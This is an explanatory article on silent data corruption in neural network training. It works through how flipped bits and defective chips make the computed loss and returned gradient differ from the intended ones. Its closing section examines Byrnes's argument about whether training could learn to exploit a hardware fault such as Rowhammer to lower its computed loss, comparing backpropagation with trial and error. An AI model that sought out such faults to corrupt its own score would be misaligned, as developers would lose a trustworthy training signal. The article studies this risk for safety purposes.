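# Nominal and computed loss when hardware faults corrupt neural network training

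## How a training step is computed and how hardware can silently get it wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. At each training step, a program computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce it. The nominal loss is the value defined by a formula in the weights and the data, while the computed loss is the number the chip produces. The two agree apart from rounding error on sound hardware, but a defective chip can make them differ by almost any amount and can also corrupt the gradients, the slopes used to adjust the weights.

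If a hardware fault makes the computed loss too low for certain weights, training might converge to those weights. Even if it doesn't, a defective chip might still change the result of training. Judging either risk requires knowing what a training step computes and where a wrong number can enter the computation.

### One training step

A network with one weight w is small enough to work out by hand. It predicts w·x for an input x, and its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)², where y is the right answer. In this example, w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5.

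The forward pass computes the prediction, 3 × 2 = 6, then the error, 6 − 5 = 1, and then the loss, 1² = 1.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes how much a small change in w would change the loss. It uses the chain rule: the slope of a chain of operations is the product of the slopes of the individual operations. It starts at the end, with the slope of the loss with respect to itself, which is always 1. Squaring has a slope of twice the error, here 2. Subtracting y has a slope of 1. Multiplying by x has a slope of x, here 2. The product is 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so a tiny increase in w raises the loss by four times as much. A network with many weights has one such slope for each weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient.

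The update comes last. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the weight change in plain gradient descent as Δw = −η∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the loss f and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, the weight moves from 3 to 2.6, the next prediction is 5.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.04. The program that applies the update is called the optimiser. Most optimisers used in practice also keep some information about earlier gradients from step to step.

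The backward pass needed two values from the forward pass, the error (1) and the input (2). In a deeper network it would also have needed the weight (3), because computing gradients for the layer below requires the slope with respect to x, which is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Training software therefore saves such values during the forward pass. *Autograd mechanics*, in the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, describes how intermediate results are saved, and *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021) explains that they must stay in memory until the backward computation has finished. The backward pass did not use the value of the loss itself. Similarly, in an example from the 2015 survey, the function's output is 11.652, but the backward pass still starts from 1.

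Large models train on thousands of chips at once. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes the common arrangement: each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the examples, the machines add their gradients together and distribute the sum, and every machine applies the same update to its own copy of the weights. An error in one machine's gradient therefore enters the sum and makes every copy wrong in the same way, so the copies still agree with one another.

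### What a flipped bit does to a number

A chip holds each number as a fixed string of bits. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing the traffic between training machines, the most common format in the training of large language models is bfloat16. It has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction (also called the mantissa). The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

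with the fraction read as binary digits after the point. Eight exponent bits give bfloat16 the same range as the older 32-bit format FP32, and *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) found that networks trained with it matched FP32 results in the same number of steps, without retuning. The price is precision, which drops to between two and three decimal digits. Some sensitive operations, the optimiser's update among them, still run in FP32.

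The number 0.75 is 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 and its fraction is one half. Flipping one bit at a time gives the following results.

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| last fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.75390625 |
| first fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| last exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
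| second exponent bit | 0 00111110 1000000 | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| first exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| sign bit | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |

The format reserves an exponent of eight ones for infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). Flipping the first exponent bit of 1.5 produces NaN. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN can spread through a whole network within a step.

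Defective chips usually corrupt a value in more than a single bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU (the kind of chip used for most training) at the level of its logic gates, fixed one gate signal at a time to 0 or 1, and compared the output of short arithmetic programs with the correct output. Of some 600 million corrupted values, about half had become zero, another 48% were ordinary numbers, and only about 1% were infinite or NaN. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. Because the simulation applied permanent defects to a cut-down model of the chip running test programs, these proportions may not carry over to a training run, where a large but valid number can still overflow a few operations later. They do make it unlikely that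 a corrupted value will be obviously wrong.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Tung and colleagues follow the Open Compute Project, an industry body, in distinguishing four possible outcomes of a hardware fault. The fault may leave the program's output unaffected. The hardware may detect the error and correct it, or detect it but be unable to correct it, in which case it raises a fault signal. In the fourth outcome, called silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and the hardware raises no signal. Google estimated that one SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, as cited by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*.

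Data-centre machines use error-correcting memory to protect against flipped bits. When a word is written to memory, a circuit computes a few extra check bits, each of which records whether a particular selection of the word's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the word is read, the circuit recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A flipped bit makes only the checks that cover its position fail. Each position has a different combination of checks, so the pattern of failures shows which bit to flip back. According to Elsen and colleagues, the usual version can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two, and the program crashes when it detects two.

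These memory checks can't detect a wrong multiplication. Suppose a multiplier returns 7 for 3 × 2. The memory circuit computes check bits for 7 and stores them with it. On every later read, the check bits match the 7, so no check fails. The code guarantees only that memory returns the value it was given, and this value was already wrong when it was stored.

Arithmetic circuits could also have error checks, but according to a University of Cambridge research page, logic is hard to protect without much overhead, and such techniques are little used outside memory. The simplest method is to run every computation twice and compare the results, which doubles the work. An error that occurs only once is even harder to catch afterwards because, as *TrainSDC* (2026) points out, it leaves no persistent state and the next execution of the same operation is correct.

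### Kinds of fault

Engineers sort faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once, and the textbook cause is a particle from cosmic radiation that strikes the chip and flips a bit. An intermittent fault comes and goes on the same device, and a permanent fault is always present. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) lists increased electrical resistance as a cause of intermittent faults and electromigration, the slow displacement of metal by the current flowing through it, as a cause of permanent ones.

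*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes stuck-at faults, in which one point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever its input, and delay faults, in which a weakened transistor or wire passes its signal on too slowly. If the signal has not arrived when the chip's clock ticks, the next stage of the circuit picks up a wrong value. Whether it arrives in time depends on voltage and clock frequency, so the chip may compute correctly for hours and then fail under load. The paper classifies this as a permanent fault with intermittent effects, because the damage remains even when the chip computes correctly. Some of these chips had defects that factory testing missed, and others wore out in service. Meta (2025) mentions devices that begin to fail computational checks only after months of use.

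Faults also differ in whether they depend on the data, which matters more for what follows than how long they last. A wire permanently stuck at 0 causes an error only when the bit on it should be 1. A particle strike can happen whatever the chip is computing, but the size of the error depends on the number it hits. The bit flip that turns 0.75 into 2.6 × 10³⁸ turns 3 into practically zero. A fault is wholly independent of the data only if it adds the same error to every result, as an adder would if its output were always one too high. During training, the numbers passing through the chip depend on the weights, so a fault whose occurrence or size depends on those numbers is a weight-dependent fault, and its error changes with the weights.

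### A processor core at Facebook, 2021

The early public accounts of SDC in data centres concerned ordinary processors. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reported that processor cores at Google were making computational errors that manufacturing tests had not detected. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced one such error at Facebook (now Meta) to the instruction that caused it.

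A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size and skipped any file of size zero. For some files that were not empty, the computation returned zero, so the program never wrote them out, and a downstream application reported lost data. The failures were sporadic, and the engineers traced them to one machine, whose system logs were clean. When they ran the job on a single thread, the failures became consistent, occurring only on core 59 and always for the same inputs. For example, core 59 always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

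The core also made errors on other inputs. It returned 0 instead of 1 for 1.1³, and 32809 instead of 26854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷, which would be hard to recognize as wrong by eye. To find the faulty instruction, the team cut 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to a 60-line test. Facebook ran a library of such tests on hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of defective processors. Dixit and colleagues stress that these failures were reproducible, unlike the radiation errors that earlier research had mostly studied. Core 59's failures had looked random because its defect, though lasting, depended strongly on the data.

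### Adept's search for a faulty machine, 2023

Two years later Adept, a company training its own large models, encountered the problem in a training run. Elsen and colleagues report that the loss curve looked normal until the loss suddenly became NaN. They restarted from the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) on the same machines. The curve looked the same as before, but the NaN appeared at a different step.

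That was suspicious but proved nothing, because two healthy runs of the same job also differ slightly. Parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and because of rounding, the order affects the last digits of the sum. So the team switched to a deterministic mode, in which every run must reproduce every digit. The runs now matched exactly until the first NaN, which still appeared at a different step each time. Then one run diverged from the others with a slightly different loss instead of a NaN.

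The error-correcting memory's counters showed nothing unusual, so Elsen and colleagues concluded that a calculation was going wrong in some part of the hardware that error-correcting codes do not cover. To find the faulty machine, they ran the same deterministic job separately on each machine and compared the answers. One machine produced a different answer within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the job ran for weeks without a NaN. A simpler test, which checks only the results of matrix multiplication, sometimes confirmed that a machine was bad and sometimes missed the fault, because real training uses more of the hardware.

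The NaNs were a nuisance, but without them nobody would have looked for a fault. The slightly different loss disturbed the team more, because nothing would have stopped that run and the optimiser would have kept computing gradients and updating the weights. They could not tell whether this had already happened in earlier runs, or with what effect. Gradient descent is supposed to reduce the loss its designers wrote down, but if the machine computes a different number, it is unclear what gradient descent is reducing.

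## Nominal loss, computed loss and the gradient backpropagation returns

Let f be the nominal loss and F the computed loss, both functions of the weights w. For a given set of examples, f(w) is the number that exact arithmetic would give, and F(w) is the number that the machine produces.

The returned gradient, g, is the vector that the backward pass sends to the optimiser, with one entry per weight. Despite its name, g may not be the gradient of f or F, and sometimes it is not the gradient of any function. The letters f and F come from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued in 2021 that backpropagation follows f and so may not reach the minimum of F.

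F is harder to define than f. With a permanent fault, F can still be an ordinary function of the weights, because a circuit like Facebook's core 59 always gives the same wrong answer for the same input. With an intermittent fault, two evaluations at the same weights can give different numbers, so F means the number the machine produced in a particular evaluation.

The optimiser receives only g. What training reduces therefore depends on which function, if any, has g as its gradient.

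### A training step with errors in it

Kong, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes*, write the training step to allow for errors in both the forward and backward passes. The errors may come from rounding, compressing data sent between machines, or hardware faults. The network is a chain of n operations, here h₁ to hₙ, and the last one outputs the loss. A tilde marks a value that may be wrong. Kong and colleagues also include a penalty term on the weights, which they treat as exact. Without that term, the step is as follows.

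| Stage | Computation |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | ỹᵢ = hᵢ(ỹᵢ₋₁, wᵢ) + δᵢ |
| Backward pass | ṽᵢ₋₁ = (∂hᵢ/∂y)ᵀ ṽᵢ + εᵢ |
| Gradient | gᵢ = (∂hᵢ/∂w)ᵀ ṽᵢ |
| Update | wᵢ ← wᵢ − η gᵢ |

The forward pass starts from the input, ỹ₀ = x, and its last output, ỹₙ, is the computed loss F. The backward pass starts from ṽₙ = 1. Each backward signal ṽᵢ measures how much the loss would change if the output of operation i changed slightly. The slopes ∂hᵢ/∂y and ∂hᵢ/∂w describe how the output of operation i changes with its input and its weights. For layers with many values, the slopes are matrices and ᵀ marks a transpose, but with one value per layer the products are ordinary multiplications.

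The fault term δᵢ is the difference between operation i's actual output and the correct output for the input it received. The error εᵢ is the corresponding difference for the backward signal. Setting every δ and ε to zero gives the ordinary training step.

The program evaluates the slopes at ỹᵢ₋₁, the value that actually occurred, because it saved that value. A forward fault can therefore change the gradient even if the backward pass is free of errors. An error in the backward signal also propagates to every earlier layer. The third line has no error term of its own, so representing a multiplier fault in the computation of gᵢ itself would require adding one. That error would affect only the weights of layer i.

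Real defects differ in which pass they affect. Ma and colleagues found that some defective machines produced no wrong values in the backward pass, while another produced wrong values for nearly 1% of one attention layer's backward pass. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that faults injected into the backward pass had much more severe consequences for training than faults injected into the forward pass, because corrupted gradients go straight into the update.

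### The term that backpropagation omits

To see what a forward fault does to g, treat the fault terms as if they were extra inputs. Let L(w, δ) be the loss that the chain produces when the weights are w and the fault terms are δ, with each free to vary separately. If δ(w) stands for the errors that the machine makes at the weights w, then

f(w) = L(w, 0)

F(w) = L(w, δ(w))

Now suppose that the backward pass is clean, so every ε is zero. Adding δᵢ to a result has a slope of 1, so the addition itself leaves the chain rule unchanged. The fault changes only the values at which the program evaluates the other slopes. The backward pass therefore computes the slope of L with respect to w while δ stays fixed:

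g = ∂L/∂w, evaluated at (w, δ(w))

This is the gradient of a perturbed loss in which the fault terms are frozen at their current values. The true gradient of F also has to account for the way the fault terms change when the weights change. By the chain rule,

∇F = g + Σᵢ (∂δᵢ/∂w)ᵀ ṽᵢ

Backpropagation omits the sum. One factor in each of its terms is already available, because ṽᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to a change in the output of operation i, and δᵢ is such a change. The other factor, ∂δᵢ/∂w, is how the fault's effect on that output changes with the weights, and nothing in the program contains it. The rule that multiplying by x has a slope of x describes the mathematical operation, so it stays the same whichever multiplier on the chip performs it.

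If the fault terms do not depend on the weights, the sum is zero and g equals ∇F. If the fault alters only the final loss value, after the last number the backward pass needs, g equals ∇f. For a weight-dependent fault inside the network, g generally equals neither. Some weight-dependent faults switch on abruptly when a number crosses a threshold. F then jumps at that point and has no gradient there, and g is unaffected by the jump until training has crossed it.

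### One weight and four faults

A network with one weight shows these differences in numbers. The prediction is wx with x = 2, the target is 6, and the loss is half the squared error, so

f(w) = ½(2w − 6)²

At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the error is −4. The nominal loss is 8, and its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. The minimum is at w = 3, where the loss is zero.

Suppose first that the only fault is a defective register that turns the final 8 into 0, so F is 0. The backward pass still starts from 1 and uses the error of −4 and the input of 2, so g is still −8. If the register holds 0 at every step, the gradient of F is zero everywhere, yet descent still reaches w = 3. The formula for ∇F also gives zero at w = 1, because the fault term is −f(w), its slope there is +8, and −8 + 8 = 0.

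This relies on the backward pass not needing the loss value. That holds for a squared error, but the slope of eᶻ is eᶻ itself, so a library can save the output of an exponential and reuse it as the slope. If a loss ended in an exponential and the fault hit the saved output, the whole gradient would be wrong by the same factor as that output.

A fault earlier in the forward pass has a different effect. Suppose a faulty adder always adds 1 to the prediction. At w = 1 the prediction becomes 3, the error −3 and the computed loss 4.5, and g is −3 × 2 = −6. Because the added term is constant, −6 is also the gradient of F. Descent stops when the corrupted prediction equals 6, at w = 2.5. F is then 0, so the fit looks perfect in the log, but the nominal loss is 0.5. Kong and colleagues give a similar example with the function x². If a constant error δ is added to x in the forward pass, gradient descent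 with a step size below ½ converges to −δ instead of 0, and reducing the step size further only slows convergence.

Now suppose the forward multiplier returns 10% too much. At w = 1 the prediction is 2.2, the error is −3.8 and the computed loss is 7.22. The backward pass still uses the textbook slope of 2, so g is −3.8 × 2 = −7.6. The faulty multiplication actually has a slope of 2.2, so the gradient of F is −3.8 × 2.2 = −8.36. The difference between the two gradients, −0.76, is the omitted term, which is the error times the 0.2 slope of the fault term 0.2w. With the fault term frozen at its w = 1 value of 0.2, the perturbed loss that g follows has its minimum at w = 2.9. As w grows, the fault term grows too, and that minimum moves to a lower w. Descent stops near w = 2.73, where the nominal loss is about 0.15.

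In the last case the forward pass is clean, but the backward pass flips the sign of the signal, passing on +4 instead of −4. The error is ε = 8, and g becomes +8. F still equals f, so the logged loss is correct, but every update moves w in the wrong direction. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 0.2 and then to −0.92, and the loss rises from 8 to about 15.7 and then 30.7.

| Fault | F at w = 1 | ∇f | g | ∇F | Descent stops at |
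|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | w = 3 |
| loss register always reads 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | w = 3 |
| prediction 1 too high | 4.5 | −8 | −6 | −6 | w = 2.5 |
| forward product 10% too high | 7.22 | −8 | −7.6 | −8.36 | w ≈ 2.73 |
| backward signal has wrong sign | 8 | −8 | +8 | −8 | nowhere |

With the 10% fault, descent stops at the minimum of F, even though g is not the gradient of F, only because there is a single example, which the network can fit exactly. If we add a second example with input 1 and target 1, processed by a healthy machine, the nominal loss has its minimum at w = 2.6 and the computed loss at about 2.43. Training reaches neither minimum, because it stops where g is zero, at about 2.41.

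Random faults can add noise to the gradient without biasing it. If the error on the prediction is +1 or −1 with equal probability, g at w = 1 is −6 or −10 with equal probability, which averages to the correct gradient, −8. The average of F is 8.5, which is 0.5 too high. The gradient errors cancel here only because g is linear in the prediction. Kong and colleagues show that they need not cancel in a network with nonlinear functions. Their example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25. If a fault changes an input of 0 to +2 or −2 with equal probability, the input is still correct on average, but the slope is about 0.105 either way, so the gradient is less than half of what it should be at every step.

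### Values that change between the two passes

The perturbed step assumes that the backward pass uses the same values as the forward pass, even if those values are wrong. A storage fault can break this assumption by changing a saved value after the forward pass has used it. F is then correct, but the backward pass uses a value that never entered the loss. Error-correcting codes would normally catch a single flipped bit, but only in the parts of the chip that have them.

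The vector g may then not be the gradient of any function. With one weight this can't happen, since any continuous g is at least the gradient of its own integral, so the smallest example has two. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 0. The error is w₁ + w₂, and each entry of the correct gradient equals that error. Suppose that at every step the saved copy of x₁ changes from 1 to 2 before the backward pass reads it. The first entry of g doubles and the second stays the same:

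g = (2(w₁ + w₂), w₁ + w₂)

If these were the slopes of a surface, adding them up along a path would give the change in height. Going round the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back gives changes of 1, 1.5, −3 and −0.5, which total −1. No surface can have these slopes, because the total change in height around a closed path must be zero.

Engineers sometimes create such a mismatch on purpose. Some networks use step-shaped functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through them returns zeros. Engineers usually fix this with the straight-through estimator, which runs the step function in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smoother function in the backward pass. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, note that the result is "generally not the gradient of any function".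 For a small two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs, they proved that two common substitutes still point downhill on average and that training with them converges. With a third, which treats the step as a straight line, training can become unstable near certain minima. So g can train a network without being a gradient if it points roughly the right way, which engineers can ensure by their choice of substitute but a hardware fault would do only by luck.

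Recomputation is another source of mismatch. To save memory, many training programs discard the values inside a block of layers and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. If a transient fault corrupted the first computation, the second is correct. In a two-layer version of the example, the first layer computes a = w₁x and the second computes w₂a, with both weights at 1, x = 2 and a target of 6. The correct gradient is −8 for each weight. A transient +1 on a makes the prediction 3 and the error −3. If the program saved the corrupted a, g is −6 for w₁ and −9 for w₂, which is the gradient of the perturbed loss. If it recomputes a, g is −6 for both. This is the gradient of neither loss, because the error comes from the faulty pass and the slopes come from the clean one. Getting −8 for both weights would require recomputing everything, including the error. With a permanent fault,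 recomputation on the same circuit produces the same wrong value.

### Multipliers that are wrong by design

For most defects, nobody knows how the error depends on the weights, so the size of the omitted term is unknown. Approximate multipliers, circuits that give slightly wrong products to save power, are an exception because their designers know the error for every pair of inputs. Meng, Burleson and De Micheli (2025), in *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining*, write the output as WX + ε(W, X), the exact product plus an error that depends on both inputs. (Their ε is a forward error, the δ of the perturbed step.) Earlier training software for these circuits used the slopes of exact multiplication, which treats the slope of the error as zero, the same omission as in the 10% fault example.

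Meng and colleagues measured how much restoring the missing term improves accuracy. They took two image-recognition networks trained with exact arithmetic, switched them to 14 approximate multipliers, and retrained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. With exact multipliers, the networks classified between 92% and 94% of the pictures correctly. After the switch, accuracy fell to 26% on average. Retraining without the missing term brought it back to 84.5%, and retraining with it reached 88.3%. The effect depended heavily on the multiplier. Restoring the term raised one network's accuracy by 17 points with one crude design, but made almost no difference with some of the more accurate designs.

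So backpropagation recovered most of the lost accuracy even with the term omitted. The result may not carry over to a defective chip. These multipliers handle integers of at most eight bits, and their errors are limited by design, whereas a defect can cause errors of any size. Meng and colleagues also had a complete table of the errors, and no such table exists for an undetected fault.

They could not use the literal slope of the multiplier either. Its output rises in steps as the input grows, so the slope is zero for most inputs and very large at the edges of the steps, and training on it works poorly. They instead averaged the output over neighbouring inputs and used the slope of the smoothed curve.

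### F is a staircase even without a fault

All computer arithmetic has steps like these. Near 1, the bfloat16 format can represent 0.99609375, 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between, so any weight from about 0.998 to 1.004 rounds to 1. In the one-weight example, F is therefore 8 throughout that interval and then jumps. As a function of a real-valued weight, F is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, while g on the same healthy chip is −8. Strictly speaking, backpropagation never computes the gradient of F, with or without a hardware fault.

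∇F is useful only as the slope across many steps of the staircase. One can measure this slope by evaluating F at a point on each side of w and dividing the difference by the distance between the points. On a healthy chip, F is 12.5 at w = 0.5 and 4.5 at w = 1.5, which gives a slope of −8, equal to g. On the chip with the 10% fault, the same measurement gives −8.36, while g is −7.6, so the fault makes ∇F and g differ even after the steps are smoothed out. The values of ∇F in the table are slopes of this kind.

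Backpropagation can get −8 from a staircase because it does not differentiate the staircase itself. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) explains that automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, works at a chosen level of abstraction. A program has no derivatives when viewed as operations on bits. Software usually differentiates it at a higher level, where each operation stands for a function of real numbers. For example, a chip may compute a sine by looking it up in a table. Even if every entry is correct to the last bit, the table is a staircase with a slope of zero. Training software that treats the operation as a sine uses the cosine as its slope and never differentiates the table. A hardware fault also lies below the level at which the software differentiates, so its slope never enters g.

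At the higher level, the result can still depend on how the program is written. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This expression always equals x, so its slope is 1. But ReLU has a kink at 0, where standard libraries set its slope to 0, so at that point they compute a slope of 0 for the whole expression. Lee and colleagues also construct a program whose computed slope is wrong at every number the machine can represent.

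Automatic differentiation is much more reliable on ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues prove that if every neuron has its own additive weight, called a bias, automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative wherever the network has one. They also prove that the share of weight settings where the network has no derivative is at most the number of kinks in the network divided by the number of values a weight can take. That divisor is about four billion for 32-bit weights but at most 65,536 for 16-bit weights, so the bound is uninformative for a 16-bit network with more kinks than that. The proofs restrict the weights to machine numbers but assume that every operation on them is exact, so they support the claim that g equals ∇f when rounding errors inside the computation are negligible.

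*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) drops that assumption and models rounding after every operation. It proves that for almost any choice of outputs and almost any choice of gradients, some network produces both. One such network could perform its task correctly while its returned gradient is zero for every input. These networks are purpose-built and exploit the small differences that appear when rounded multiplications are done in a different order, so the theorem does not suggest that ordinary training goes wrong in this way. It also concerns gradients with respect to the input rather than the weights. Still, it shows that correct outputs do not, in general, guarantee correct gradients.

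### What does read the loss value

Some training software scales the loss before the backward pass, but this does not make the gradient depend on the loss value. *TrainSDC* describes multiplying the loss by 2ᵏ before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by 2ᵏ before the update, which makes the gradients less vulnerable to bit flips in between. The multiplication changes the slope from which the backward pass starts, from 1 to 2ᵏ. With k = 3 in the one-weight example, the backward pass starts from 8 and returns −64, and the division gives −8. If the register holding the loss had read 0 instead of 8, the scaled loss would have been 0, but the gradient would still have been −8.

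Other parts of a training system do use the computed loss. A step-skipping rule, for example, discards an update that looks abnormal. The skip-step optimizer in OLMo-core, a library for training language models, can skip an update when either the latest loss or the size of the gradient is too many standard deviations above its recent level (*Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*). By default, it uses a window of 128 steps and a threshold of six standard deviations. A corrupted loss that is far too high could therefore make it discard a correct gradient. If the bad value then entered the window, it would also inflate the standard deviation and could let a real spike through during the next 128 steps. Optax, another training library, has a rule that checks only the size of the update, so a fault confined to the loss register cannot trigger it.

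Most learning-rate schedules depend only on the step number, but some reduce the step size when the loss stops falling. Early stopping ends a run when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. A team may also keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss, or try several hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) and continue with the best. These decisions all depend on F. Choosing the lowest of several losses favours machines whose computed losses are too low, though the choice is limited to runs and checkpoints that already exist. Some optimisers estimate the slope by comparing losses at nearby weights instead of using backpropagation, so they follow F, including the term that backpropagation omits.

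### Two senses of "the wrong function"

People can say that training follows "the wrong function" and mean opposite things, depending on which minimum they want.

The function f is the wrong one for anyone who wants to minimize F, such as Meng and colleagues, whose networks will keep running on the approximate multipliers and need weights that suit them. It is also the wrong one for anyone who worries that training might find and exploit a fault that lowers the computed loss. Omitting the term reduces accuracy for Meng and colleagues, but it protects against exploitation because g contains no information about how changing the weights would change the fault.

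A developer whose chip has a defect usually wants to minimize f, so the perturbed function is the wrong one to minimize. Leaving the fault out of the backward pass does not help, because the fault still changes the values that the pass uses to compute g.

The constant +1 on the prediction shows why the two senses need separate answers. The omitted term is zero, so g equals the gradient of F and descent goes to the minimum of F at w = 2.5. Descent did not steer towards the fault, because the fault is equally large at every weight. The developer still ends up with the wrong weight and a logged loss of zero.

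## Does training learn to exploit a fault that lowers the computed loss?

In the 2021 blog post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes considered whether an AI system that learns only by prediction could do anything dangerous. In most such training, the right answer already exists when the network makes its guess. The next word of a training text, for example, was written long before the run, so the network gains nothing by trying to influence it. Byrnes allowed one exception, that a network might score better by corrupting the memory that holds the answer or the score. His example was Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows.

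Byrnes recommended backpropagation over trial and error because he thought it gave some protection against training learning to exploit a hardware fault. A commenter objected that if Rowhammer improves the loss, the gradient will push the weights in that direction. Byrnes answered by distinguishing f from F.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise of Byrnes's argument is that, for certain weights, merely running the network corrupts the processor, so the register holding the loss contains the wrong bits. The computed loss F differs from the nominal loss f at those weights and equals it everywhere else. The second premise is that backpropagation applies the derivative rules of the intended operations, so it computes ∇f, not ∇F. Byrnes concludes that training "won't necessarily walk its way towards the minimum of F". The commenter accepted this.

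Under this conclusion, training could still reach weights that corrupt the loss, but the lower computed loss would not lead it there or keep it there. If training reaches such weights by chance, Byrnes expects the next updates to be as likely to abandon them as to keep them. He writes that trial and error would keep and improve the exploit, as would numerical differentiation, which measures slopes by changing each weight slightly and running the network again.

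The second premise is strictly true only when the fault doesn't change any value that the backward pass uses. But the argument holds even when g differs from ∇f, as long as g lacks the term for how the fault changes with the weights. Backpropagation omits that term for any hardware fault.

### A region where the register reads −5

The one-weight network shows the difference between the methods. Its nominal loss is f(w) = ½(2w − 6)², with a minimum of 0 at w = 3. Suppose the only fault is that the loss register reads −5 whenever w is between 0.9 and 1.1. The minimum of F is then −5 throughout that region, and a method that minimises F should end up there.

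Training starts at w = 1, in the middle of the region. Backpropagation uses the error of −4 and the input of 2, so g is −8, as it would be on a machine without the fault. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.8, then to 2.28 and 2.57, and on towards 3. The logged loss is −5 at the first step and an ordinary positive value at each later step.

Numerical differentiation estimates the slope from the loss values in the register. With probes 0.01 to either side of w = 1, both values are −5, so the measured slope is zero and w stays at 1. Probes 0.5 to either side both fall outside the faulty region, so the measured slope is −8 and w leaves the region just as it does under backpropagation.

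Trial and error makes a random change to w and keeps the change only if the computed loss falls. Starting from w = 1, it can never leave the region, because no weight outside it has a computed loss below 0.

| Method | Result at w = 1 | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, step size 0.1 | g = −8, w moves to 1.8 | w = 3 |
| Numerical differentiation, probes at ±0.01 | slope 0, w stays | w = 1 |
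| Numerical differentiation, probes at ±0.5 | slope −8, w moves to 1.8 | w = 3 |
| Trial and error | no change lowers F | w = 1 |

Starting a run outside the region tests whether a method will enter it and stay. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and a safety limit stops any update from moving w by more than 0.05. Backpropagation passes through the region and continues to 3. Numerical differentiation with the narrow probes also moves w up in steps of 0.05 until it reaches 0.9, where one probe reads 8.9 and the other −5. The measured slope there is about −700, so w takes another full step to 0.95, where the measured slope is zero and training stops. Without the limit, the slope at 0.9 would have moved w about 70 units, so even a method that measures F needs small steps to settle into a narrow fault.

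Trial and error can move a run away from the correct answer. If the run starts at w = 3, where the nominal loss is already zero, and each random change can be anything from −2 to +2, one proposal in 40 lands in the region. Only these proposals lower F, so the run will eventually accept one and then stay in the region permanently.

Developers use backpropagation because it is efficient, and the protection it gives is a side effect. Byrnes notes that numerically measuring the slope of the loss with respect to each of a million weights takes 1,000,001 runs of the network, whereas backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass.

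### When the corruption reaches the gradient

Byrnes adds the caveat that Rowhammer could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but argues that this wouldn't generally lock in the error or start a search for weights that corrupt the gradient more reliably.

Training could still lock in the fault if, between 0.9 and 1.1, the fault also set the backward signal to zero. Then g would be zero, w would stay at 1, and the logged loss would be −5 at every step. Training would not have searched for this result, and w would stay at 1 even if the register read +500. An optimiser that carries over part of its earlier updates might keep moving w until it left the region, but one that uses only the current gradient would stop. In a large network, the fault would have to cancel the gradient of every weight on every batch of examples, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Byrnes's claim that nothing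 would then refine the fault holds even in this case.

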